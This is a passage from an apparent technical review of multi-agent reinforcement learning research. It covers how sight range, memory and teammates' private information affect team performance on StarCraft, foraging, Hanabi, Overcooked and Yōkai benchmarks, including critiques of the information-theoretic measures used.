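DSR had the higher mean in 20 of the 28 settings, the same mean in one and a lower mean in seven. It did not help on 3s5z, one of the maps where open-loop MAPPO teams do as well as teams with observations. In the small warehouse, neither team learned much. DSR's result there, 0.036 ± 0.072, is consistent with one run with 0.18 deliveries and four runs with none.

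The spreads also suggest that a long range lowers the mean score by making some runs fail completely, while others do well. On MMM2 at a range of 21, a mean of 0.190 with a spread of 0.266 is possible only if at least one of the five runs won about half its battles or more. In the foraging task with two items, a score of 0.769 ± 0.384 is consistent with four runs at about 0.96 and one that never learned.

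A team fixed at the longest range is also a weak baseline for DSR. On MMM2, DSR with ranges up to 21 won 71.4% of battles, but the team with SMAC's standard range of 9 won 69.0%, so most of the benefit came from avoiding a bad range. On 10m_vs_11m, the gain over the standard range is larger, with DSR winning 68.0% of battles compared with 40.2%.

### Short ranges first

Liao and colleagues also trained QMIX at each fixed range on one task per benchmark. In foraging, the team with a range of 2 led after two million steps, followed by the teams with 4 and then 6. By the end, its performance had levelled off and the teams with 4 and 6 had overtaken it. DSR tended to choose short ranges early and longer ones later.

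In the warehouse, DSR tried longer ranges at first but soon returned to a range of 1. In the StarCraft task, it gradually increased the range from 6 to 12 and did better than every fixed range. It could not have done so just by finding the best fixed range, so training at several ranges must have helped the agents learn.

Changing the range on a simple schedule can provide some of this benefit. In foraging, Liao and colleagues divided training into five equal phases with ranges of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. Agents trained this way did better than agents with a fixed range of 10 but worse than agents with DSR, and their return dropped each time the range changed.

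In the foraging task with four items, DSR also did much better than a fixed range when used with IQL, VDN, IPPO and MAPPO. With all of these except VDN, DSR usually moved from shorter to longer ranges. This need not contradict the earlier study, in which IPPO and MAPPO did poorly at a range of 2, because DSR can switch to a longer range once the agents can use it.

DSR still depends on which ranges the designer offers. In foraging, the set {2, 6, 10} worked better than {1, 6, 10} or {3, 6, 10}, apparently because agents learn especially fast at a range of 2. Offering all ten ranges slowed training. The window length made little difference, and values of $c$ between 1 and 2.5 worked best.

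Liao and colleagues also report that DSR beat CAMA on three StarCraft tasks with three to five agents. They switched off CAMA's coach so that neither method could use outside information. The result therefore compares DSR with CAMA's attention mechanism, not with the complete method.

### Redundant copies in the training state

Liao and colleagues used joined observations as the training state, so a longer range changed both the agents' inputs and the input to QMIX's mixing network. The main results cannot show which change caused the harm.

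In an additional experiment on 8m_vs_9m, QMIX tended to do worse as the sight range grew when its mixing network received joined observations. This trend was less noticeable when the network received the simulator's own state, which is the same at every range. Much of the decline therefore seems to come from the mixing network's input, and standard SMAC experiments would not have this problem.

In a further test, Liao and colleagues let all eight agents see the entire map and varied only how many of their observations went into the joined state used in training. One observation already describes nearly everything, so each extra one mostly repeats the same units from another position. The win rate fell significantly as more observations were added. Since the agents saw the same things in every version, the redundancy in the training state must have caused the drop.

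The joined state cannot fully explain the dilemma, because IQL has no central network and also learned faster with a short range in Papoudakis and colleagues' foraging tasks. Recurrence does not remove the effect. In the foraging task with four items, Liao and colleagues found that recurrent networks did better than feed-forward ones at the same range, but both did better with shorter ranges.

### A map where seeing further helps

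Yu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Coordination through Common Operating Picture Integration*, found the opposite of the dilemma on the StarCraft map 1o_10b_vs_1r. A flying scout (the Overseer) and ten exploding Banelings have to destroy a single Roach. The Overseer and the Roach start together in one of the four corners, and the Banelings start in random places. The Overseer therefore knows where the Roach is, but most Banelings with a short sight range do not.

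Yu and colleagues trained QMIX at six ranges. They then tested each team on its training task and on three versions with different starting positions:

- In Test 1, the Overseer starts near the Roach's corner instead of exactly in it.
- In Test 2, the Overseer and the Roach start together anywhere on the map.
- In Test 3, the Overseer starts in the middle, far from the Roach.

The table gives win rates over 20,000 battles:

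| Sight range | Training task | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.3% | 38.1% | 24.5% | 31.8% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 64.3% | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| 15 | 66.7% | 61.1% | 51.7% | 35.1% |
| 20 | 72.2% | 70.7% | 51.9% | 9.0% |
| 25 | 95.1% | 91.5% | 52.9% | 20.7% |
| 30 | 98.9% | 94.3% | 67.7% | 48.5% |

On the training task, the win rate rose with every increase in range, from 39.3% to 98.9%. This is a very large effect, yet Liao and colleagues describe the results as somewhat similar to their own finding that the range matters little when QMIX receives the simulator's state.

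Yu and colleagues conclude that a longer range also helps teams cope with unfamiliar starting positions. Test 3 only partly supports this, because the team with a range of 10 did better than the team with 30, and the team with 20 won only 9.0% of its battles. One possible reason is that the Overseer marks the Roach's position at the start of every training battle. Banelings that see the Overseer from far away could learn to head for it, which would mislead them when the Overseer starts in the middle. The differences may also be partly due to chance, since the table does not show how much results vary between training runs.

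Communication can replace a longer sight range in these tasks. Yu and colleagues' agents use messages from each other to build a "common operating picture", an estimate of the full state centred on each agent. They had win rates of 98.0% on the training task and 71.4% on Test 3. On the same tasks, MASIA had win rates of 86.2% and 16.5%, and QMIX agents that could see the full state during battles had win rates of 96.6% and 60.2%.

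The comparison with MASIA is uneven, however, because Yu and colleagues' agents also know the starting state. The Roach mostly stays in place on this map, so an agent that knows the starting state needs few messages. Communication mattered more on 3s_vs_5z, where blocking all messages lowered the win rate by about 20% in one test.

### Does the extra information decide the action?

Yu and colleagues attribute their result to the task, in which agents must find the enemy before attacking it. This suggests more generally that a wider view helps when the added information determines the action and otherwise only enlarges the input. The StarCraft results fit this fairly well. On 1o_10b_vs_1r, a Baneling can use the added information to decide where to go. On 8m_vs_9m, a Marine with a sight range of 9 already sees every enemy it can shoot, and seeing further brings little benefit.

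The foraging results do not fit this pattern. On the ten-by-ten grid, a full view gives every algorithm the same additional information about where the food is, but it raised IPPO's highest return from 0.70 to 0.98 and lowered QMIX's from 0.90 to 0.84. An optimal team would benefit equally from the information in both cases, so the difference must come from how the algorithms learn.

Useful information can hurt a team that receives it too early. In the foraging task with four items, all four agents have to choose the same item. If they all see the whole grid, a shared rule such as "start with the item nearest the bottom-left corner" lets them agree on one. Yet QMIX with a fixed range of 10 scored only 0.338, against 0.798 with DSR.

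"Enlarges the input" is also inaccurate for LBF and SMAC, where the number of input values does not depend on the range. At a longer range, more of these values change between steps, and the network has to learn which changes to ignore. The generalisation is therefore a better predictor of what an optimal team would gain from a wider view than of what a particular algorithm will gain.

### Programs that do not have to learn

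A program written by hand or by a machine can help separate the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of learning it. If any policy works at a given sight range, the information available at that range is sufficient. Zhang and colleagues used the coding agent Codex, which read SMAC's source code and wrote control programs. They tested these programs at ranges of 5, 9 (the standard) and 15.

They ran the original programs unchanged at the new ranges. They also let Codex revise each program once for the new range, without running the game or seeing any results. For comparison, they trained QMIX with three seeds. The table shows win rates in per cent, with the spread where it is large or concerns QMIX:

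| Map | Range | QMIX | Original program | Revised program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | 5 | 83.7 ± 25.7 | 93.3 | 96.3 |
| | 9 | 69.8 ± 28.4 | 100 | – |
| | 15 | 66.0 ± 43.4 | 100 | 100 |
| 8m_vs_9m | 5 | 95.3 ± 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| | 9 | 94.8 ± 6.5 | 85.3 ± 18.2 | – |
| | 15 | 96.7 ± 2.5 | 97.7 | 71.3 |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 5 | 31.0 ± 53.7 | 5.7 | 34.0 ± 6.1 |
| | 9 | 6.3 ± 5.4 | 100 | – |
| | 15 | 21.7 ± 36.7 | 100 | 100 |

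On 3s5z_vs_3s6z, the programs won every battle at sight ranges of 9 and 15, while QMIX won few. The agents therefore had enough information to win, and QMIX's difficulty was in learning how to win.

At a range of 5 on this map, one of the three QMIX runs must have won 93% of its battles and the other two none, because no other results would give a mean of 31.00 and a standard deviation of 53.69. A winning policy therefore exists at this range too, although the average scores suggest that the task itself became harder. The other two QMIX runs and Codex's single revision failed to find such a policy.

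In all nine combinations of map and range, at least one trained team or program had a win rate of about 93% or more. Shortening the range from 15 to 5 therefore lowers the best achievable win rate by at most about seven percentage points on these maps. However, Zhang and colleagues kept the shooting range at 6 and left the action masks unchanged, so a mask can still reveal an enemy just beyond a sight range of 5.

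QMIX's steady results on 8m_vs_9m also contrast with those of Liao and colleagues, whose QMIX teams won 45.2% of games on this map at a sight range of 9 and 23.4% at 15. The two studies trained QMIX differently, as the scores at the standard range show, but the contrast still fits the idea that joined observations, rather than the wider view itself, caused much of the decline.

The program for 8m_vs_9m lost almost every battle at a range of 5, even though QMIX won 95.3%. The program's code suggests two reasons. The Marines are numbered, and each one predicts which enemy each visible lower-numbered teammate will shoot. It subtracts the expected damage from that enemy's health, then chooses its own target based on the health that remains. If all the Marines see each other, their predictions agree and they spread their fire sensibly. At a range of 5 they see different teammates, so their predictions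 can conflict. The program also considers only visible enemies as targets, so a Marine ignores any enemy that its mask allows it to shoot but its sensor does not show.

The program for 3s_vs_5z uses no information about teammates. Each Stalker shoots at the enemies when it can and otherwise moves away from them. At a range of 5, this program still won 93.3% of its battles. The decisive information therefore depends on the policy as well as the task. In 8m_vs_9m, for example, one way of playing requires a view of distant teammates, but QMIX found another that does not.

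Codex's revisions were unreliable, partly because it could not test them. On 8m_vs_9m at a range of 15, the revision lowered the win rate from 97.7% to 71.3%. The original program's 97.7% is higher than the 85.3% at the standard range, but the change in range may not be the cause. The spread of 18.2 at the standard range comes from separately written programs, while the much smaller spread at 15 may come from repeated tests of one of them.

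Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap, with a single agent, between whether a task can be solved and whether the agent learns to solve it. In MiniGrid, a collection of small grid tasks, they trained DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network, to reach a goal among moving obstacles. It succeeded in 90.7% of episodes with a seven-by-seven view and in 4.7% with a view of the whole grid. The full view also replaced coordinates centred on the agent with coordinates fixed to the grid, so the two views differed in more than range. After one revision, the programs succeeded in every episode with the full view, which shows that the task was still solvable.

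## Whether trained teams use memory and their teammates' information

Agents in a high-scoring team may have remembered what they saw and worked out what their teammates knew, or they may have succeeded without doing either. The score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, but researchers can test for them by withholding observations or memory, swapping teammates, or measuring how strongly the agents' actions depend on what they have seen.

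### A game that agents can win without looking

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Prediction Game. At every step, each of four agents chooses an action and predicts what every other agent will choose. Each agent observes only its two neighbours' previous actions. The team shares a reward that rises with the number of correct predictions.

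They trained IPPO teams with recurrent and feed-forward networks, and blind versions of both. Blind agents receive no observations, no record of their own actions and no time step. A blind recurrent agent can still count steps in its memory, but a blind feed-forward agent has the same input all the time, so its action probabilities never change. After training, Tessera and colleagues replaced two of the four agents with partners that follow a fixed rule:

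| Network | Score with the original team | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Feed-forward | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Feed-forward, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind teams did nearly as well as the others because agents can make themselves predictable. If one agent always plays action 2 and another always plays action 0, their teammates can learn these habits during training and don't need to check them later. Such a habit is a convention, a rule that works only because the whole team follows it. The game has no randomness apart from the agents' own choices, so an open-loop policy can earn the maximum, as on a StarCraft map with a fixed start.

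The agents that could see relied on conventions too. Their actions depended only weakly on their observations and memories, and their scores also fell by about half when their partners changed. With new partners, recurrent agents that could see scored 4.80 and blind ones scored 4.57, a difference well within the statistical uncertainty.

Whether this is a failure is debatable. The goal in a Dec-POMDP is to find the best joint policy, and in this game constant actions are as good as any other policy. Tessera and colleagues therefore blame the task's design, not the learning algorithm. The convention becomes a problem only if the agents later have to work with a partner they did not train with.

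### Conventions in established benchmarks

The same weakness appears in games where observations matter. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) compares scores in self-play, where agents play with the teammates they trained with, and in cross-play, where they play with agents from another training run of the same algorithm. In two-player Hanabi, IPPO teams average 24.53 out of 25 in self-play and 15.63 in cross-play. IPPO agents average 3.96 when paired with a bot that follows human players' conventions.

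In one Overcooked V2 layout, the average return falls from 145 in self-play to −81 in cross-play. Each team has evidently learned to use its own signals, which another team interprets differently.

Training can avoid conventions this arbitrary. A version of IPPO that keeps the agents' choices more random during training averages 24.48 in Hanabi self-play and 24.43 in cross-play. But it scores only 4.41 with the bot, so agents that agree across training runs may share a convention that no other players use.

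### Partners that follow a cycle

In a follow-up experiment, Tessera and colleagues trained agents from scratch alongside two fixed partners. With $A$ possible actions, partner $i$ plays

$$a_i(t) = \left(i + \left\lfloor t/k_i \right\rfloor + \phi_i\right) \bmod A.$$

Partner $i$ repeats each action $k_i$ times before moving to the next, and $\phi_i$ shifts the sequence by a random amount in every episode. For example, with four actions, $k_0 = 3$ and $\phi_0 = 1$, partner 0 plays 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and then starts again.

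An agent cannot rely on a convention to make these predictions, because the partners do not adapt and the shift changes every time. An agent that sees partner 0 play 1 knows that the next action will be 1 or 2. Without memory, its best prediction is a repeat, which is right two times in three. An agent with memory can count the repeats and predict every later action correctly.

Recurrent agents learned to predict the cycles, feed-forward agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The agents' actions also depended much more on observations and memory than in the earlier experiment. Both experiments used the same network and algorithm, so the earlier agents were able to use their observations but ignored them because their task did not require them.

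However, inferring where a fixed partner is in its cycle is like locating a hidden object in a POMDP. The experiment therefore shows that these agents can learn to remember, but not that two learning agents will use each other's private information.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

The same group (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) then examined established benchmarks in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*. They trained IPPO and MAPPO on 37 scenarios, each with recurrent and feed-forward networks and ten random seeds. The StarCraft maps came from SMAX, which reimplements the original SMAC battles and the SMACv2-style ones.

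The simplest measure is the memory gap, the difference in average return between matched recurrent and feed-forward teams:

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = J(\pi_{\text{RNN}}) - J(\pi_{\text{FF}}).$$

A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the sizes of the positive and negative differences, determines whether the recurrent teams were reliably better.

The other measures use information theory. The entropy $\mathbb{H}(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$, and equals one bit for a fair coin. Conditional mutual information is the amount by which learning $X$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already knows $Z$:

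$$\mathbb{I}(X; Y \mid Z) = \mathbb{H}(Y \mid Z) - \mathbb{H}(Y \mid X, Z).$$

In the table, $O_i$ and $A_i$ are agent $i$'s current observation and action, and $\tau_i$ is everything it observed and did before.

| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| History–action relevance | $\mathbb{I}(\tau_i; A_i \mid O_i)$ | How much an agent's past helps to predict its action, beyond its current observation |
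| Private information flow | $\mathbb{I}(\tau_i, O_i; A_j \mid \tau_j, O_j)$ | How much one agent's history helps to predict another's action, beyond the other's own history |
| Action coupling | $\mathbb{I}(A_i; A_j \mid O_i, O_j)$ | How closely simultaneous actions go together, beyond what current observations explain |
| Directed action information | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{I}(\tau_i; A_j \mid \tau_j)$ | How much one agent's past helps to predict another's next action, averaged over $T$ steps |

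Tessera and colleagues divide each quantity by the total uncertainty to be explained, which gives a value between 0 and 1. They approximate $\tau_i$ with the recurrent network's internal state or, for feed-forward agents, with a window of recent steps.

In the food example, suppose the blind agent waits for its teammate to move and then follows. Before it sees that move, its next action is equally likely to be left or right. Knowing the teammate's history, which includes where the food is, removes that one bit of uncertainty, so the directed action information is 1 after scaling.

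Action coupling would detect two agents that see nothing but agree to alternate between left and right, because each agent's action reveals the other's. It would miss a convention of always going left, because the agents' actions would never vary and there would be no uncertainty to explain. The blind feed-forward teams in the Prediction Game relied on roughly this kind of fixed convention.

Estimates from limited data can be positive even when the true value is zero. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffle each agent's actions within every episode and recalculate the measures. Shuffling separates the actions from their original time steps, so any remaining dependence is an artefact. They count a measure as present if its original value is above the average for the shuffled data. They use the highest value among the agents, and a scenario needs only one combination of algorithm and network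 to pass.

### Results by benchmark

The table shows how many scenarios passed each test. To count as benefiting from memory, a scenario must have both a significant memory gap and history–action relevance above the baseline. The second condition excluded none of the 37 scenarios.

| Benchmark | Benefit from memory | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
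| Multi-Agent Particle Environment | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi, two players | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
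| **Total** | **16 of 37** | **26 of 37** | **24 of 37** | **30 of 37** |

Memory raised returns in fewer than half the scenarios. In the particle environment, it helped most in Speaker-Listener, where the listener learns its goal only through messages. That task also had the highest directed action information of the three tasks, which fits the one-way flow of information from speaker to listener.

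Overcooked V2 adds hidden information to a game that was fully observable, and private information flow appeared in 9 of its 11 layouts, compared with 1 of 5 in the original. Tessera and colleagues take this as support for the measure. They also found private information flow in two thirds of the original StarCraft maps and two thirds of the SMACv2-style maps, which suggests that the redesign may not have achieved its designers' aim of making teammates' information more important.

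In MaBrax, each agent controls part of one robot, so a joint's past movements affect what the agent at the neighbouring joint senses next, and therefore how it responds. The high directed action information could arise this way without any deliberate coordination.

### A problem with the baseline

Some of these results cannot reflect the use of memory. A feed-forward agent receives only its current observation, so its history can affect its action only through that observation, and its true history–action relevance is zero. Yet on MaBrax's four-legged ant, the estimate for IPPO is 0.46 with feed-forward networks and 0.02 with recurrent ones. The estimate is also higher for feed-forward agents in four of the five Overcooked V1 layouts.

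The baseline probably does not catch this because of the shuffling. The estimator needs to compare moments with the same observation, but when observations consist of many numbers, it can find only similar ones. The agent's history then appears to help predict the action because it contains details of the current observation that the comparison missed. Shuffling the actions removes their connection with the current observation as well as with the history, so the baseline does not include this error and cannot correct for it in the original estimate.

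Private information flow has a more basic problem. Under decentralised execution, agent $j$ chooses its action from its own history alone:

$$P(a_j \mid \tau_i, o_i, \tau_j, o_j) = \pi_j(a_j \mid \tau_j, o_j).$$

Given $j$'s history, the teammate's history therefore adds no information, and the exact private information flow is zero for every such team. The only exceptions are teams whose agents share random numbers or have another source of information, such as a revealing action mask. In the food example, the second agent learns what its teammate knew by watching it move. That observation is part of the second agent's own history, so the measure is zero even though its action depended on the teammate's private information.

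This still holds when the network's internal state or a short window replaces the full history, because either one, together with the current observation, contains everything the network uses. The 26 positive results must therefore come largely from estimation error, so they are weak evidence about private information. The contrast between the two versions of Overcooked may still reflect a real difference between the layouts, but V2 also had more chances to pass because it was tested with four combinations of algorithm and network, while V1 was tested with two.

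The equal shares on the StarCraft maps likewise do not show that SMACv2's redesign failed, especially as there are only three maps of the new kind. A more direct test is to give agents the missing information and see whether they do better. In the *AgentMixer* comparison on SMACv2, agents given this information did no better, which is better evidence that the redesign failed.

Tessera and colleagues warn that the estimates are biased and that borderline cases need care. Many values are also very small. For example, all five Overcooked V1 layouts pass the test for action coupling with values of only 0.01 to 0.02. The memory gap avoids these problems because it compares returns.

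### When memory does not help

The memory gap has its own difficulty, because it depends on how well each network learns. Let $V^*_{\text{mem}}$ and $V^*_{\text{react}}$ be the best values possible with and without memory, and let $\ell$ be the amount by which a trained team falls short of the best value for its type. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{Mem}} = \left(V^*_{\text{mem}} - V^*_{\text{react}}\right) - \left(\ell_{\text{RNN}} - \ell_{\text{FF}}\right).$$

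The first bracket is how much agents could gain from memory on the task. It cannot be negative, because an agent can ignore its memory. The second bracket is the extra loss from training a recurrent network. A gap of zero may mean that memory is useless, or that it is useful but hard to learn to use.

Overcooked V1 shows how much performance recurrent networks can lose because they are harder to train. Its agents see the whole kitchen, so memory has essentially no benefit, yet the median gap in the Asymmetric Advantages layout is −220. On Overcooked V2, the median gaps range from about −61 to 31, and none is a significant gain. If recurrent networks are similarly hard to train there, that difficulty could hide a real benefit from memory. The result of 0 out of 11 is therefore weak evidence about whether V2 requires memory.

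A positive gap can also be misleading. Memory raised returns on the SMAX versions of 2s3z and 3s5z, but on these maps in the original benchmark, open-loop teams, which received the time step but no observations, did as well as teams with observations. The audit's feed-forward agents don't receive the time step, but a recurrent agent can count steps. It may therefore gain from knowing the time step without remembering anything about the battle.

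Hanabi is the hardest case to judge. A player cannot see its own cards and has to consider why its partner gave a particular hint, which seems to call for memory, but the median gap is only 0.279 points and is not significant. The group's 2025 paper concluded from a similar result that players can solve the game without its history. The audit is more cautious and says that IPPO and MAPPO failed to make good use of recurrent networks.

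One reason may be that the observations in the 2025 experiments included the entire discard pile, which agents would otherwise have to remember. Tessera and colleagues note that other observation functions might require memory, so the finding is about this version of Hanabi, not the card game in general.

A feed-forward team's score is better evidence of whether memory is needed than the gap between its score and a recurrent team's. If the feed-forward team averages $J$ points in a game with a maximum of 25, memory can add at most $25 - J$. This would be less than half a point for a team that matched the 24.53 points of the IPPO agents in Chirra and colleagues' comparison. A feed-forward score close to the maximum therefore proves that memory is hardly needed in self-play. If the feed-forward team scores poorly and a recurrent network does no better, memory could still be useful.

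Chirra and colleagues suspect that long histories do matter in Hanabi. The best program their AI coding agents wrote averaged 21.93 in self-play, and they think recurrent networks do better because the networks can keep track of everything that has happened. But they did not compare recurrent with feed-forward networks, so this remains a hypothesis. Memory could also be more valuable with an unfamiliar partner, because a player has to learn that partner's conventions during the game.

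### Providing the memory

Another way to test a task is to give agents the information they would otherwise have to remember. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) calls a task memory-improvable if agents with more state information do better than agents with less, when other factors are roughly equal. Its collection of single-agent tasks, POBAX, includes only memory-improvable tasks.

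They illustrate the idea with the game Battleship, in which a player fires at hidden ships on a grid. It can have three kinds of observation:

- whether the last shot hit
- a grid with the results of all shots so far
- the same grid with the positions of the ships

The second kind provides a perfect memory, so a player with only the first kind could in principle do equally well by recording its shots. The third kind reveals facts that memory could not supply, so the resulting score is an upper bound that players often cannot reach.

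If a perfect memory improves the score but a recurrent network does not, memory is useful for the task but the network has not learned to remember what it needs. In all the POBAX tasks, memory-based algorithms did better than agents with only the current observation and worse than agents with additional information.

The comparison still depends on how well the agents learn. In two robot-control tasks, Tao and colleagues found that recurrent agents without velocity readings beat feed-forward agents that saw the full state, so missing information cannot have been the main obstacle for the feed-forward agents. The number of parallel simulations and the network width also changed the results considerably, so POBAX comes with recommended settings for each task.

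POBAX does not cover teams, but the idea also applies to them if one distinguishes an agent's own past observations from its teammates' observations. Giving each agent a record of its own past observations tests the value of memory. This does not change the best achievable return, because the agent could have kept that record itself. Giving an agent a teammate's observations can raise the best achievable return, and tests the value of private information.

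### A game that requires memory

*The Yōkai Learning Environment* (Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test for teams. It turns the card game Yōkai into a benchmark in which two to four players must group face-down cards by colour. On each turn, a player looks at two cards, moves one card, and then turns over or places a hint card. The other players see which cards the player looked at, but not their colours.

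A player can end the game early for a much higher score, but the team gets little or nothing if the colours are not yet grouped. In the smallest version, with nine cards and two players, a team that never ends the game early earns at most 4 points. The game lasts at most eight turns, so each player can look at no more than eight of the nine cards, and sees the last of them only in its final turn. To end the game early, a player has to infer some colours from its partner's behaviour. For example, if the partner looks at two cards and puts them side by side, the cards are probably the same colour.

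The game therefore has meaningful partial observability, since each player knows colours that matter to the other's decisions. It is a Dec-POMDP rather than a Dec-MDP because the current observations do not include the colours of cards that nobody is looking at.

Ruhdorfer and colleagues also created a version with perfect memory, in which players can always see the colours of cards they have already looked at. The table shows self-play scores for two players and nine cards. The learning algorithm, Other-Play, randomly recolours and rotates the board for each player during training to discourage arbitrary conventions.

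| Players | Memory | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play, recurrent network | Perfect | 6.6 |
| Other-Play, recurrent network | The network's own | 0.0 |
| Other-Play, transformer with memory | The network's own | 0.3 |
| Humans | Their own | 5.7 |

If Ruhdorfer and colleagues had compared recurrent and feed-forward networks only without this aid, both might well have scored about zero, leaving no memory gap. Tessera and colleagues' test would then have counted Yōkai as a game in which agents do not benefit from memory. The score of 6.6 shows that they benefit greatly. The human average comes from only 25 games by five people, but it confirms that players can do well without the aid.

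Programs can do this too. Chirra and colleagues gave AI coding agents a description of the game and two hours to write and test a program that uses only a player's own observations and a private memory. Without the perfect-memory aid, programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.1 points in self-play, and those by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 6.3. A program can store each card's colour in a table as soon as it observes it, while a recurrent network has to learn to do this from rewards alone.

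These programs also worked well with unfamiliar partners. Claude's programs averaged 6.9 when paired with programs from its other, independent runs, while IPPO agents with perfect memory fell from 7.5 in self-play to 1.6 in cross-play. The coding agents were told to write programs that would cooperate with independently written partners, whereas IPPO optimises only for the team it trains with. The IPPO agents had all the memory they needed, but they had learned to interpret moves in a way that made sense only within their own team.
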